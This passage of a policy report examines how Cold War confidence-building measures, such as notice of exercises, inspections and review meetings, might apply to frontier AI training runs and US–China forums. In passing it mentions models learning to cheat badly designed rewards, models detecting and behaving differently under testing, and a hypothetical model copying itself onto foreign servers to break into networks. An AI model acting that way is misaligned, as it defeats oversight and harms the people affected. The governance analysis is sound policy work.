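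| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Loss also did not distinguish three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

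Kaplan also argues that companies could make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers do not pay for low loss. To make a finished model look less capable, they would have to either sell a worse product or lie about the results, which auditors could more easily detect. A cap on pretraining alone might also push companies to train smaller models with more intense reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's tests of four models from the same period, those with stronger pretraining behaved better, with scores ranging from 3.19 for the weakest to 2.67 for the strongest on a scale where lower is better. Kaplan treats this as only early evidence, partly because the strongest model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested.

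Comparing companies would be difficult too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that scores depend on which text developers test on and how they split it into pieces. Anthropic's latest released model has a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's has a loss of 0.761, but these numbers do not show which model is better. States that wanted a common limit would need a common test, using text that no developer had trained on.

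Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model's ability, its capacity to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up research. Combining measures also makes sense for a notification system, because they become available at different times. A developer can state its planned compute before a run, report loss during pretraining, and let others test the model at the end. It could state only compute and chips in advance with much confidence, so these would remain useful as a trigger even if they were unsuitable as a limit.

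### How much notice would be enough?

Take a run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the developer gets 40 per cent of that in practice. The run therefore takes:

5×10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 1.25×10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days.

If training starts on 1 March 2027 and ends around 24 July, the Stockholm rule would require notice by 18 January, 42 days before the start. The run would last more than three times as long as the notice period, so inspectors could make several visits during training. A state that missed the January deadline could still give useful notice in February or March.

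Smaller runs are harder. The next table shows how long the same cluster would take to reach each of the thresholds.

| Threshold | Source | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California and New York laws; revoked US order | 29 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | 69 hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty | 7 hours |
| 10²² FLOP | Monitoring level in MIRI's draft treaty | 4 minutes |

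If inspectors requested a visit when a run of 10²⁵ FLOP began and entered the country 36 hours later, as the Stockholm rules allowed, the run would be more than half over. They would miss a run of 10²⁴ FLOP entirely. The lower the threshold, the more verification has to depend on continuous monitoring instead of visits.

Long forecasts raise the opposite problem, because models improve so quickly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of software tasks that models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures length by the time a skilled person would need, and counts a model as able to complete a task if it succeeds half the time. At that rate, a two-year calendar would span almost seven doublings, or roughly a hundredfold increase. If a model could complete 27-hour tasks at the start, its successor at the end could complete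 tasks of about 2,700 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. Even in the 42 days before a run, task length would grow by about 30 per cent.

A government could not say much two years ahead about what its companies' models would be able to do, and a rival would have little reason to trust the forecast. The government could say more about buildings, chips and electricity, which companies have to order well in advance. A long-range calendar of new data centres would therefore probably be more useful than one of training runs.

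### A wait after training

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes putting the delay after training. The fear is "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build better models, which build still better ones, with less and less human control. To slow this process, the proposed American law would include a rule barring a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified government agency could make the wait much longer.

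In the example above, the developer would finish training on 24 July 2027 but could not use the model for such research until some time between 22 September and 22 October. Outsiders would have those two or three months to test the model. When notice is given before training, there is no model to test yet.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how long this would delay automation. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown. If the rule started in January 2027 and covered every improvement in the models, the group's median estimate is that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The uncertainty is wide, but a wait of this length evidently allows time to check a model and not much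 more. Lifland would prefer a cap on the compute that companies may use for AI research.

Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait without waiting for a law. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate, calculating that it would add 84 days over six generations of models. Lifland is less critical, partly because the company would gain practice with the method. Anthropic also said it would postpone the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Lifland's model suggests that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue.

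That estimate is a problem for anyone who wants to copy Stockholm closely, because a rule about when a large run may start controls only one stage of the work. A waiting period would cover a use of the model that may be more dangerous than training. But rivals would find it harder to check, since they would have to know what a company's researchers were doing with the model every day.

### What a notice would contain, and what it would give away

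An AI version of a Stockholm notice might include:

- the developer, the operator of the data centre and an official whom other governments can contact
- the sites taking part, and the number and type of chips at each
- the expected compute, as a range
- the dates of pretraining, reinforcement learning, first use inside the company and planned release
- the model's general purpose, including any military use and any use in developing its successors
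- the safety tests the developer plans, and the results that would make it stop

An announcement of a training run would not need to include the training data, the algorithms or the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that store what the model has learned, and anyone who obtains them can run the model. Compute, like a tank, is just as useful after its owner declares the total, but an algorithm loses value once a rival knows how it works, as a software exploit does.

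Even a short notice would reveal something useful to competitors. If a company announced a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and the resulting model matched a rival's that had used three times as much compute, the rival would learn that a threefold saving was possible and might put more people to work on finding it. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's figures would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", and McCandlish accepted that disclosing compute would put Anthropic at some disadvantage. Both companies decided that disclosure was worth it, but their figures were for finished runs, whereas a notice would describe planned ones.

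Thieves would learn from an announcement where a valuable model was going to be and when. The locations of the largest data centres are rarely secret, so the dates would probably be more sensitive. States could reduce the risk by announcing ranges, as the Stockholm calendar did with its 14-day window for the start of an exercise, and by giving the details only to inspectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends that states declare their use of AI chips through technology that keeps the details confidential.

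A more basic difficulty is that announcing a training run might lead rivals to speed up their own work. Notice of an exercise could reassure neighbours that no attack was coming, but notice of a training run means that the sender will soon have a stronger model, which may be what rivals fear. The notice could still calm them if they had imagined something larger or more secret. This would matter most if each side was racing partly because it overestimated the other. If both already had a fair idea of how advanced the other was, notices alone would do little, and they would have to come with limits on what each side did with its models.

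### What inspectors could check

Three long studies examine how states might verify an agreement on AI. Baker and colleagues, mainly from the American research organisation RAND, interviewed 18 experts for theirs. Harack, Trager and colleagues wrote *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) for a research group at Oxford, and Scher and Thiergart wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) for MIRI. All three studies assume that a government might try hard to cheat.

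| Task | Possible now | Needs research or new hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Find the chips | Inspectors count them and install cameras; intelligence agencies look for hidden sites | Chips that prove their own location |
| Confirm what the chips did | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | Network taps, power sensors, secure records on the chip, a data centre that both sides trust |
| Test the right model | Evaluators test a model that the host presents | Proof that it is the model the host trained and uses |

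Inspectors would first have to find the chips. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could start immediately if governments let inspectors in. The inspectors would count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none left the building. A team of four, the size of a Stockholm team, would need to count 100,000 chips in 48 hours. Each person would have to check more than 500 an hour without sleeping, so in practice inspections would need larger teams, samples and seals. Scher and Thiergart would also track chips from the factory onwards, which is more reliable than searching for secret data centres because few companies make advanced chips.

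Confirming what the chips did is the hardest part. A data centre could keep a register of every job, and inspectors could then check whether enough unexplained chip time remained for a forbidden run. The cluster in the example can perform 5×10²⁶ FLOP in 145 days. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, inspectors would have to account for 98 per cent of the cluster's capacity, or 99.8 per cent for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

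They could check the register by rerunning samples of the declared work and comparing the results. But the host would not let a rival take its code home, and the rival would not trust the host's computers. All three studies therefore discuss a data centre or smaller cluster that both sides have examined and regard as secure, though nobody has built one for this purpose. Baker and colleagues also describe devices that would record the traffic between chips or measure their electricity use. Owners could attach some of these to existing chips, but engineers still have to design them and test them against determined cheating.

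Scher and Thiergart consider it especially promising to restrict how much data can flow in and out of a small group of chips. The chips could still run models that answer customers' questions, but could not efficiently contribute to a large training run elsewhere. This would require only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access for inspectors, who would not need to see the code.

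Whistleblowers and interviews need no new equipment. Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective, while Baker and colleagues consider their value unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues' view seems safer when a government is itself breaking the rules, since it can punish anyone who talks. These methods would probably work better against a company hiding something from its own government.

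Spreading a training run over several sites is also a problem. Scher and Thiergart warn that data centres with about 5,000 chips each might jointly carry out a large run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small sites. A rule that counted each data centre separately would encourage splitting runs up, as Russia did with its exercises. States could instead count all the work that contributes to one model, but they would need to know which sites were working together.

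Evaluators could instead test the finished model, but the host could present a weaker model than the one it uses. Some chips can already run a test inside a sealed area that neither side can look into, which could help show that the model is the right one. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a well-equipped state. The tests are also immature, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

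The studies seem to disagree about how soon verification could work. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on computations in data centres today, but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful even if an agreement is needed very soon, because more access for inspectors can often make up for missing technology. They differ mainly on the political question of how much access governments would allow. A government that let foreign inspectors stay in its data centres and read its code could prove a great deal now. Harack and colleagues assume that governments will also use AI for military and intelligence work and will refuse such access, which seems the more realistic assumption for rivals.

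Military exercises were easier to verify under the Stockholm system than AI training runs would be. Inspectors needed to recognise a division in a field, and the major powers had usually already spotted it by satellite. Satellites can also find a large data centre, and its power supply gives a rough idea of its size, but satellite images don't show what it is computing. An early agreement could therefore cover the number and location of chips, while the parties would largely have to trust each other's declarations of how the chips were used.

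### Evaluators inside the companies

Two American companies have already let outsiders in. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff members access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. In November OpenAI agreed to admit assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed area of work. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to do this, and Lifland supports the idea.

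Like Stockholm's observers, these evaluators come because the host has invited them, but they see much more than an observer on a guided programme did. METR's staff can question researchers, study internal data and stay for months. They can examine a model before its release, and they are well placed to notice whether the company is keeping to a waiting period.

The companies retain some control over what the public learns. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can insist on narrow redactions. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. In its report on Anthropic, published on 5 November, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Outsiders could hardly have established this without such access. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative,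 saying it could help other developers move faster.

Stockholm's observers were officers from the states that felt threatened, and they reported to their own governments. METR and the other assessors are private organisations chosen by the companies they assess. A Chinese official who distrusted Anthropic would have little more reason to trust an American non-profit, and an American official could not rely on a Chinese evaluator chosen by a Chinese developer. The companies have shown that outsiders can work inside a frontier developer without halting its research, but not that either government would admit evaluators chosen by the other.

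## Which standing forums on advanced AI exist or have been proposed?

Governments discuss advanced AI in several international forums, but as of December 2026 none combines five features that the CSCE had by 1986: membership of the main rivals, regular review of commitments, linked subjects, military content and verification. The United States and China started a dialogue on AI in September 2026 but have published no rules for it. Larger forums meet more regularly but mostly avoid military matters, and none can check what a government or company is doing.

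### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the Geneva talks had no second round.

The current US-China dialogue on AI began during trade negotiations. In September 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, held what Beijing called the first dialogue on AI (CCTV News, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). In the same round of talks, the delegations also discussed tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

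Xi then made a state visit to Washington, after which the two governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

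Each government published its own version of the agreement, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House called the new body the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Donald Trump's preferred name for the technology, while the Chinese State Council called it the AI Dialogue. The difference is harmless, but it contrasts with the practice at the CSCE, where delegates spent months agreeing on single commas.

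The more serious gap is in the incident channel. The White House did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it is unclear what notifications the two sides would give each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war.

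If a Chinese company's model copied itself onto rented servers in a third country and started breaking into American networks, American officials could ask about it through the channel. The Vienna Document gives governments 48 hours to answer similar questions about troops, but Washington and Beijing have announced no deadline for AI incidents. Beijing could reply after a week, or deny that an incident had occurred, without breaking any published commitment.

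Some Chinese commentators wanted the November round to settle these points. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, reported that negotiators had run short of time in September and had left the details for later. It proposed three topics:

- a common way to classify risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control
- rules on which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it does not
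- a broader framework in which China takes a full part and more countries have a say

The American government is unlikely to accept the broader framework. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

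Even a channel without detailed rules could be useful if officials got used to using it. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Routine contact would at least show whether someone answers, as the OSCE's communication checks do for its cyber contacts.

### What happened in November

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use their next meeting to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

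Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement goes beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, but its scope is uncertain because Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions. A drone choosing a single target would fall under the first wording but perhaps not the second. Neither version included a way to verify compliance, and an observer who sees a missile launch cannot tell whether a person or a program ordered it.

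It is unclear whether the dialogue itself held a separate round in November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round only as scheduled for that month. In it, Gilad Abiri called the September agreement a good first step but noted that an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. Abiri wanted the governments to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

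Because the dialogue grew out of trade talks, negotiators could link AI safety to other subjects, as the CSCE's negotiators did. China wants fewer restrictions on AI chips, and the United States could offer this in return for greater openness about Chinese models. Instead, it tightened chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved. Bessent said that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI. Keeping the two separate protects the understanding from disputes over chips, but it also means that neither side is using chips to bargain for stronger commitments.

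The two presidents plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. For now, the dialogue depends heavily on both of them wanting to keep meeting. The Final Act, by contrast, committed governments to a review meeting two years later, whatever their relations were by then.

### The AI summits

The longest-running series of high-level meetings on advanced AI began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised potentially catastrophic risks from the most capable models. Summits followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026.

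The United States and China have both kept attending the summits, but they have not always agreed. China signed the Paris declaration and the United States refused. Both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which was broader and committed them to little. Each host also shifted the focus somewhat, and the agenda widened from dangerous models to investment, jobs and access to the technology. Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, while France replaced "Safety" with "Action" and India chose "Impact".

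The most specific promises came from companies. In Seoul, sixteen developers, including the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. Each developer was to explain which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to posing them. Several companies missed the deadline. The Paris summit had no session for governments to review each company's promises, unlike the CSCE meetings in Belgrade and Madrid, where delegates reviewed one another's records.

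The summits produced a shared source of evidence, the *International AI Safety Report*. Participants at Bletchley commissioned it, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The report, published in full in January 2025 and February 2026, reviews research on what AI can do and what risks it poses. Governments can use it to argue from the same facts, but it was never meant to establish whether a particular government or company had kept its commitments.

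### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's forty members serve in a personal capacity and write an annual summary of the evidence. The Dialogue is a meeting for governments, companies and other groups, and the Assembly scheduled its first two sessions for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

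Every UN member can take part, so the UN process has the widest membership of any forum on AI. It covers many subjects, from safety and human rights to helping poorer countries build their own capacity. But the Assembly confined both bodies to non-military matters, so a government worried about a rival's military use of AI would have to raise it elsewhere.

The United States opposes much of this work. It voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that November, Trump again rejected global rules, while Xi urged the two countries to co-ordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The Dialogue can continue without American support, just as the other CSCE states could have continued without Malta. But an agreement on the most advanced models would have little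 effect without the United States, where many of them are made.

On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Existing UN bodies lack such oversight, and it is what Washington has most firmly rejected. The deadline is also short by CSCE standards, since the Final Act took almost three years even though it included no inspections.

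### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 six governments and ten companies issued the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Four civil-society organisations also signed, and others can still join.

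The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) has companies as signatories, whereas only states took part in the CSCE. Including companies makes sense for AI, because they design and train most frontier models and know about a problem before any government does. The signatories acknowledge that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

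The AI firms that signed the Paris Call promised to have mechanisms for shutting models down, to share alerts about serious incidents, and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak. It sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so each company can decide when testing is appropriate.

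The absence of a penalty is not necessarily fatal, since the Final Act had none either. The bigger weakness is that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The six governments are on good terms and had little reason to fear each other's AI programmes.

### Talks on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of conferences on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The conferences took place in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Participants discuss subjects that the UN Dialogue excludes, such as human responsibility for weapons and the testing of military systems.

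Support from the main powers has weakened. China endorsed the call to action in The Hague but not the document adopted in Seoul. In A Coruña only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The documents set out principles but do not require governments to tell each other which systems they are using or where.

### What the OSCE has done on AI

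The OSCE has dealt with AI mainly as one of several technologies that affect security. Its Representative on Freedom of the Media has worked for several years on how automated moderation and recommendation affect free expression. Its cyber working group has heard a briefing on AI.

Switzerland gave the subject more prominence as chair. In May 2026 it held a conference in Geneva on anticipating technologies and then issued a chair's summary. The chair writes such a summary on its own responsibility, so the summary can include ideas that lack consensus, but governments do not have to act on them.

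The text on new technologies that ministers reportedly agreed on in Lugano in December has more standing, because all 57 states, including Russia and the United States, had to consent to it. It concerns anticipating how technology will affect security, which is an easy subject to agree on because a government can discuss what a technology might do without revealing what it already has. It is also unclear who would organise any further work, because of the dispute over the next chair.

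The OSCE's membership is a more lasting obstacle. China is neither a participating State nor one of the organisation's Asian partners, which include Japan and South Korea. The OSCE could bring Russia, the United States and Europe together on military AI, but it could not host talks between the United States and China, the two countries with the strongest models, unless its members found a way to include China.

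### How the forums compare with the CSCE

| Forum | Rivals inside | Regular review | Linked subjects | Military content | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSCE, from 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes, in packages | Yes | Inspection on demand |
| US–China dialogue | Yes | Further rounds, no published schedule | Began in trade talks; no package | Human involvement in military decisions | None |
| AI summits | Both attend, but do not always sign | Frequent meetings, no formal review | Many subjects, no package | Very little | None |
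| UN Global Dialogue and panel | Both are UN members; US opposes much of the work | Sessions and annual reports | Many subjects, no package | Excluded | None |
| Paris Call | No | None scheduled | No | No specific measures | Outside testing "where appropriate" |
| REAIM | Both have attended; neither endorsed the 2026 text | Repeated conferences, no formal review | No | Yes | None |
| OSCE work on AI | US and Russia, not China | No separate review for AI | No package on AI | General discussion | None for AI |

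Some of the missing features would be easier to add than others. A summit host could put a review of earlier promises on the agenda without any country having to change its laws. Verification would require governments to admit outsiders to data centres and military programmes, and nobody can yet reliably prove what a data centre's chips have been computing.

### Proposals for confidence-building measures

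Few proposals for governing AI take Helsinki as their main model. People who want a new international body more often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear sites, or the UN's climate panel, which assesses research. Borrowing individual confidence-building measures from the Cold War has been more popular than using Helsinki as the main model.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 gave American and Soviet ships and aircraft rules for behaving safely near one another. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), the American political scientist Michael Horowitz and the defence analyst Paul Scharre suggested similar rules for autonomous military vehicles, whose behaviour a foreign crew might misread. These rules would avoid the problem of counting software because they would apply to what a ship or drone does in public view, but they would not help with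 a model that stays inside a data centre.

OpenAI and a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop in 2023 on measures for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers build other products. The proceedings, by Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and colleagues, list six:

- crisis hotlines between governments
- sharing information about incidents
- model, transparency and system cards, in which developers describe how a model works, its limits and how they tested it
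- watermarks and records of origin that help people recognise machine-made content
- joint red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, and table-top exercises, in which officials rehearse a crisis
- sharing datasets and evaluations

Some of this has since become ordinary practice. The leading American developers publish system cards with major releases, and the United States and China have agreed in principle on an incident channel. But a system card describes a model that already exists, whereas states gave notice under the Stockholm measures before an exercise began. The list also includes nothing like an inspection that the host cannot refuse. The participants recognised that companies would have to be involved because companies, rather than governments, develop most of the models.

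*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), written by Ioana Puscas for the UN's disarmament research institute, considers how governments could jointly develop such measures for AI and international security. Earlier work in the same project separated the technology's own risks, such as safety failures, security failures and mistakes in how people use it, from wider dangers such as miscalculation, escalation and the spread of weapons. The distinction matters when choosing a measure, because a hotline might stop a malfunction from turning into a war but would not keep a dangerous model from spreading.

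Miotto's proposal is closer to the Helsinki model, since it would extend the Vienna Document to military AI. Several of the document's existing procedures could be expanded to do this. In their annual exchange of military data, states could describe the tasks they give to AI. States must already demonstrate new types of major weapons to the others when they introduce them into the area the document covers, and they could do the same for autonomous weapons. The procedure for questioning unusual military activity could cover a drone swarm behaving strangely near a border.

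These additions would work best for equipment that other states' officers can see. Two identical tanks may run different software, and an update could give one of them new abilities overnight without any change an inspector would notice. An annual exchange could be out of date within days. The rules also exclude American territory, so they would not cover military models developed in the United States. Any change to the rules would need consensus, including Russia's consent.

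### Plans to make the summits permanent

The United States and China already attend the AI summits, which could be turned into a lasting institution. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2025), a memo by Lucia Velasco and colleagues, examines how to give the meetings a more stable structure. Currently, each host largely decides the agenda, the guest list and what happens to the previous host's unfinished business.

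A small secretariat could keep a record of promises from one summit to the next, and an agreed list of future hosts would stop the series from depending on a new volunteer each time. Fixing the membership would be harder, because a small group could discuss sensitive matters more freely, but the excluded countries would have less reason to accept its decisions. Governments would also have to choose between a narrow focus on frontier models and the broad agenda that drew so many countries to New Delhi.

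The AI summits could also review earlier promises before acquiring any staff, as the CSCE did. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. The promises sixteen companies made in Seoul would be an obvious place to begin, since they were written down and had a deadline.

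## What would a Helsinki-style forum on AI look like, and could rivals agree to it?

A Helsinki-style forum on AI would give the United States, China and about thirty other countries a permanent place to meet, and would tie agreement on AI safety to agreement on chips and scientific contact. The two powers have enough to offer each other, but each still hopes to win the AI race, so they are unlikely to accept the full package soon. They could more easily accept a few parts of it, such as deadlines for answering questions about AI incidents.

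### A possible design

The design that follows is this report's own, and no government has proposed it. It borrows from the CSCE but changes the features that later caused problems in the OSCE.

The forum would have thirty-two seats. Twenty would go to the places that host the most AI chips or make essential parts of them, including the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Twelve would rotate among other countries, partly to satisfy Chinese critics of exclusive clubs. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who insists that AI governance must include poorer countries. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but Beijing would not accept it as a state. The Asia-Pacific summits avoid this problem by calling their members "economies", and Taiwan attends as Chinese Taipei.

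Delegates would meet weekly in a permanent council, perhaps in Geneva. The OSCE needs consensus to choose a chair, pass a budget or extend a mission, so the forum would make all three automatic. The chair would pass to the next participant in alphabetical order, the old budget would continue until delegates agreed on a new one, and inspectors' mandates would not expire.

The founding text would fix the date of a yearly review, so that no government could cancel it in a crisis. Governments and companies would report on their earlier promises and answer questions in public. The review could end without an agreed final document. At the Belgrade review meeting, the need for consensus let the Soviet Union keep human rights out of the final text.

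The forum would negotiate on three linked groups of subjects:

| Group | Possible first commitments | Who would want them most |
|---|---|---|
| Military and loss-of-control risks | Answers about incidents within 48 hours; notice of large training runs; visits to count chips; a definition of human control over weapons | Both powers, each to learn about the other |
| Chips, trade and access to models | Clear conditions for chip licences; rules on rented computing power; limits on copying a rival's model by training on its answers | China on chips, the United States on copying |
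| Rights, information and scientific contact | Visas for safety researchers; publication of safety methods; protection for staff who report dangers | Scientists, and governments without frontier developers |

Participants would accept or reject each year's package as a whole, which is how linkage worked in 1975. Between reviews, the council could update technical figures such as the compute threshold. For the military measures, the forum could start from the Vienna Document. Miotto argues in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* that states outside the OSCE region should draw on it too.

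### Companies and votes

Companies run the training, so governments could not fill in a notice without them. Xiao (2026) describes an "expertise-authority gap" in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, in which companies and universities understand the risks best, but only governments can make policy or manage a national crisis. Xiao is deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

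Any developer above the notification threshold would prepare its own notices, send engineers to the forum's working groups and answer questions at the review. The government of the country where the data centre stands would send the notices, even if the developer was foreign, as under the Stockholm rules for foreign troops. The developer would have no vote, and would leave the room when governments set thresholds, because it might favour a threshold that covered its competitors.

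A package would pass unless at least four participants objected. An offender would therefore need three allies to block it, rather than the one it needs under the OSCE's "consensus minus one". States that objected would not be bound, and any state could make its acceptance conditional on another's.

Suppose China and two partners object to a package that requires notice of large training runs. The other 29 participants adopt it, but the United States has accepted only on condition that China joins, so American developers don't have to give notice either. The rule would prevent hold-ups like Malta's, but it could not make a commitment effective without both major powers. Weighting votes by computing power would not solve this. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI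 computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent, so the United States could outvote all the others combined.

### Chips in exchange for openness

The bargain of 1975 rested on four conditions:

- Each side had something the other wanted.
- Both sides accepted the existing balance, at least for the time being.
- Outside states could help write compromises.
- Leaders could get the agreement accepted at home, although Ford paid a political price.

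In 2026 the United States has advanced chips that China cannot yet make. According to Bessent, the best chip China may buy under licence is still Nvidia's second-tier H200 (AsiaOne). Chinese companies had also been renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres, but a new rule of 19 November restricts this. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department's export control office, said the rule would stop them from getting round existing restrictions this way.

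*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that suppliers need a licence for chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units on an official scale of processing performance, or roughly 760 H200 chips at about 15,800 units each. Data centres networked to work as one count together, so a supplier could not avoid the rule by spreading the chips over several such sites.

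China could offer notice of its largest training runs, visits to its data centres, and restraint in releasing dangerous models whose weights anyone can download. Washington has little reliable knowledge of any of these. Beijing would also gain from American openness. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, suggests in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the Communist Party probably fears an American laboratory rushing out an uncontrollable model more than it fears its own developers. It points out that nationwide chaos from such a model could threaten the party's rule.

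The new rule could help the two sides strike a bargain. A data centre that already provides significant computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Washington could grant the licence on condition that the operator reports any large training run to the forum. Rented computing power suits such a bargain better than exported chips because a supplier can cut off a customer that breaks the terms but cannot easily take back a chip.

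Some supporters of talks oppose offering concessions in exchange for cooperation on safety. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) argues that the United States should walk away if Chinese officials only want looser chip controls, because half-hearted safety work would fail. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also favors regular exchanges between experts over a trade of concessions. Sheehan's warning fits the Soviet record on human rights after 1975. But it applies less to notices and visits, because a reluctant government can still send a notice on time and let inspectors count its chips. A trade could therefore get a government to accept notices and inspections, but probably not to do serious safety research.

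China may also value the chips less than the Americans assume. Bessent said there had been few Chinese orders for the H200 because China was trying to develop its own chips, although he thought it was "probably many years behind". As Chinese chips improve, Washington can get less in return for easing its controls.

### Would either side accept the present balance?

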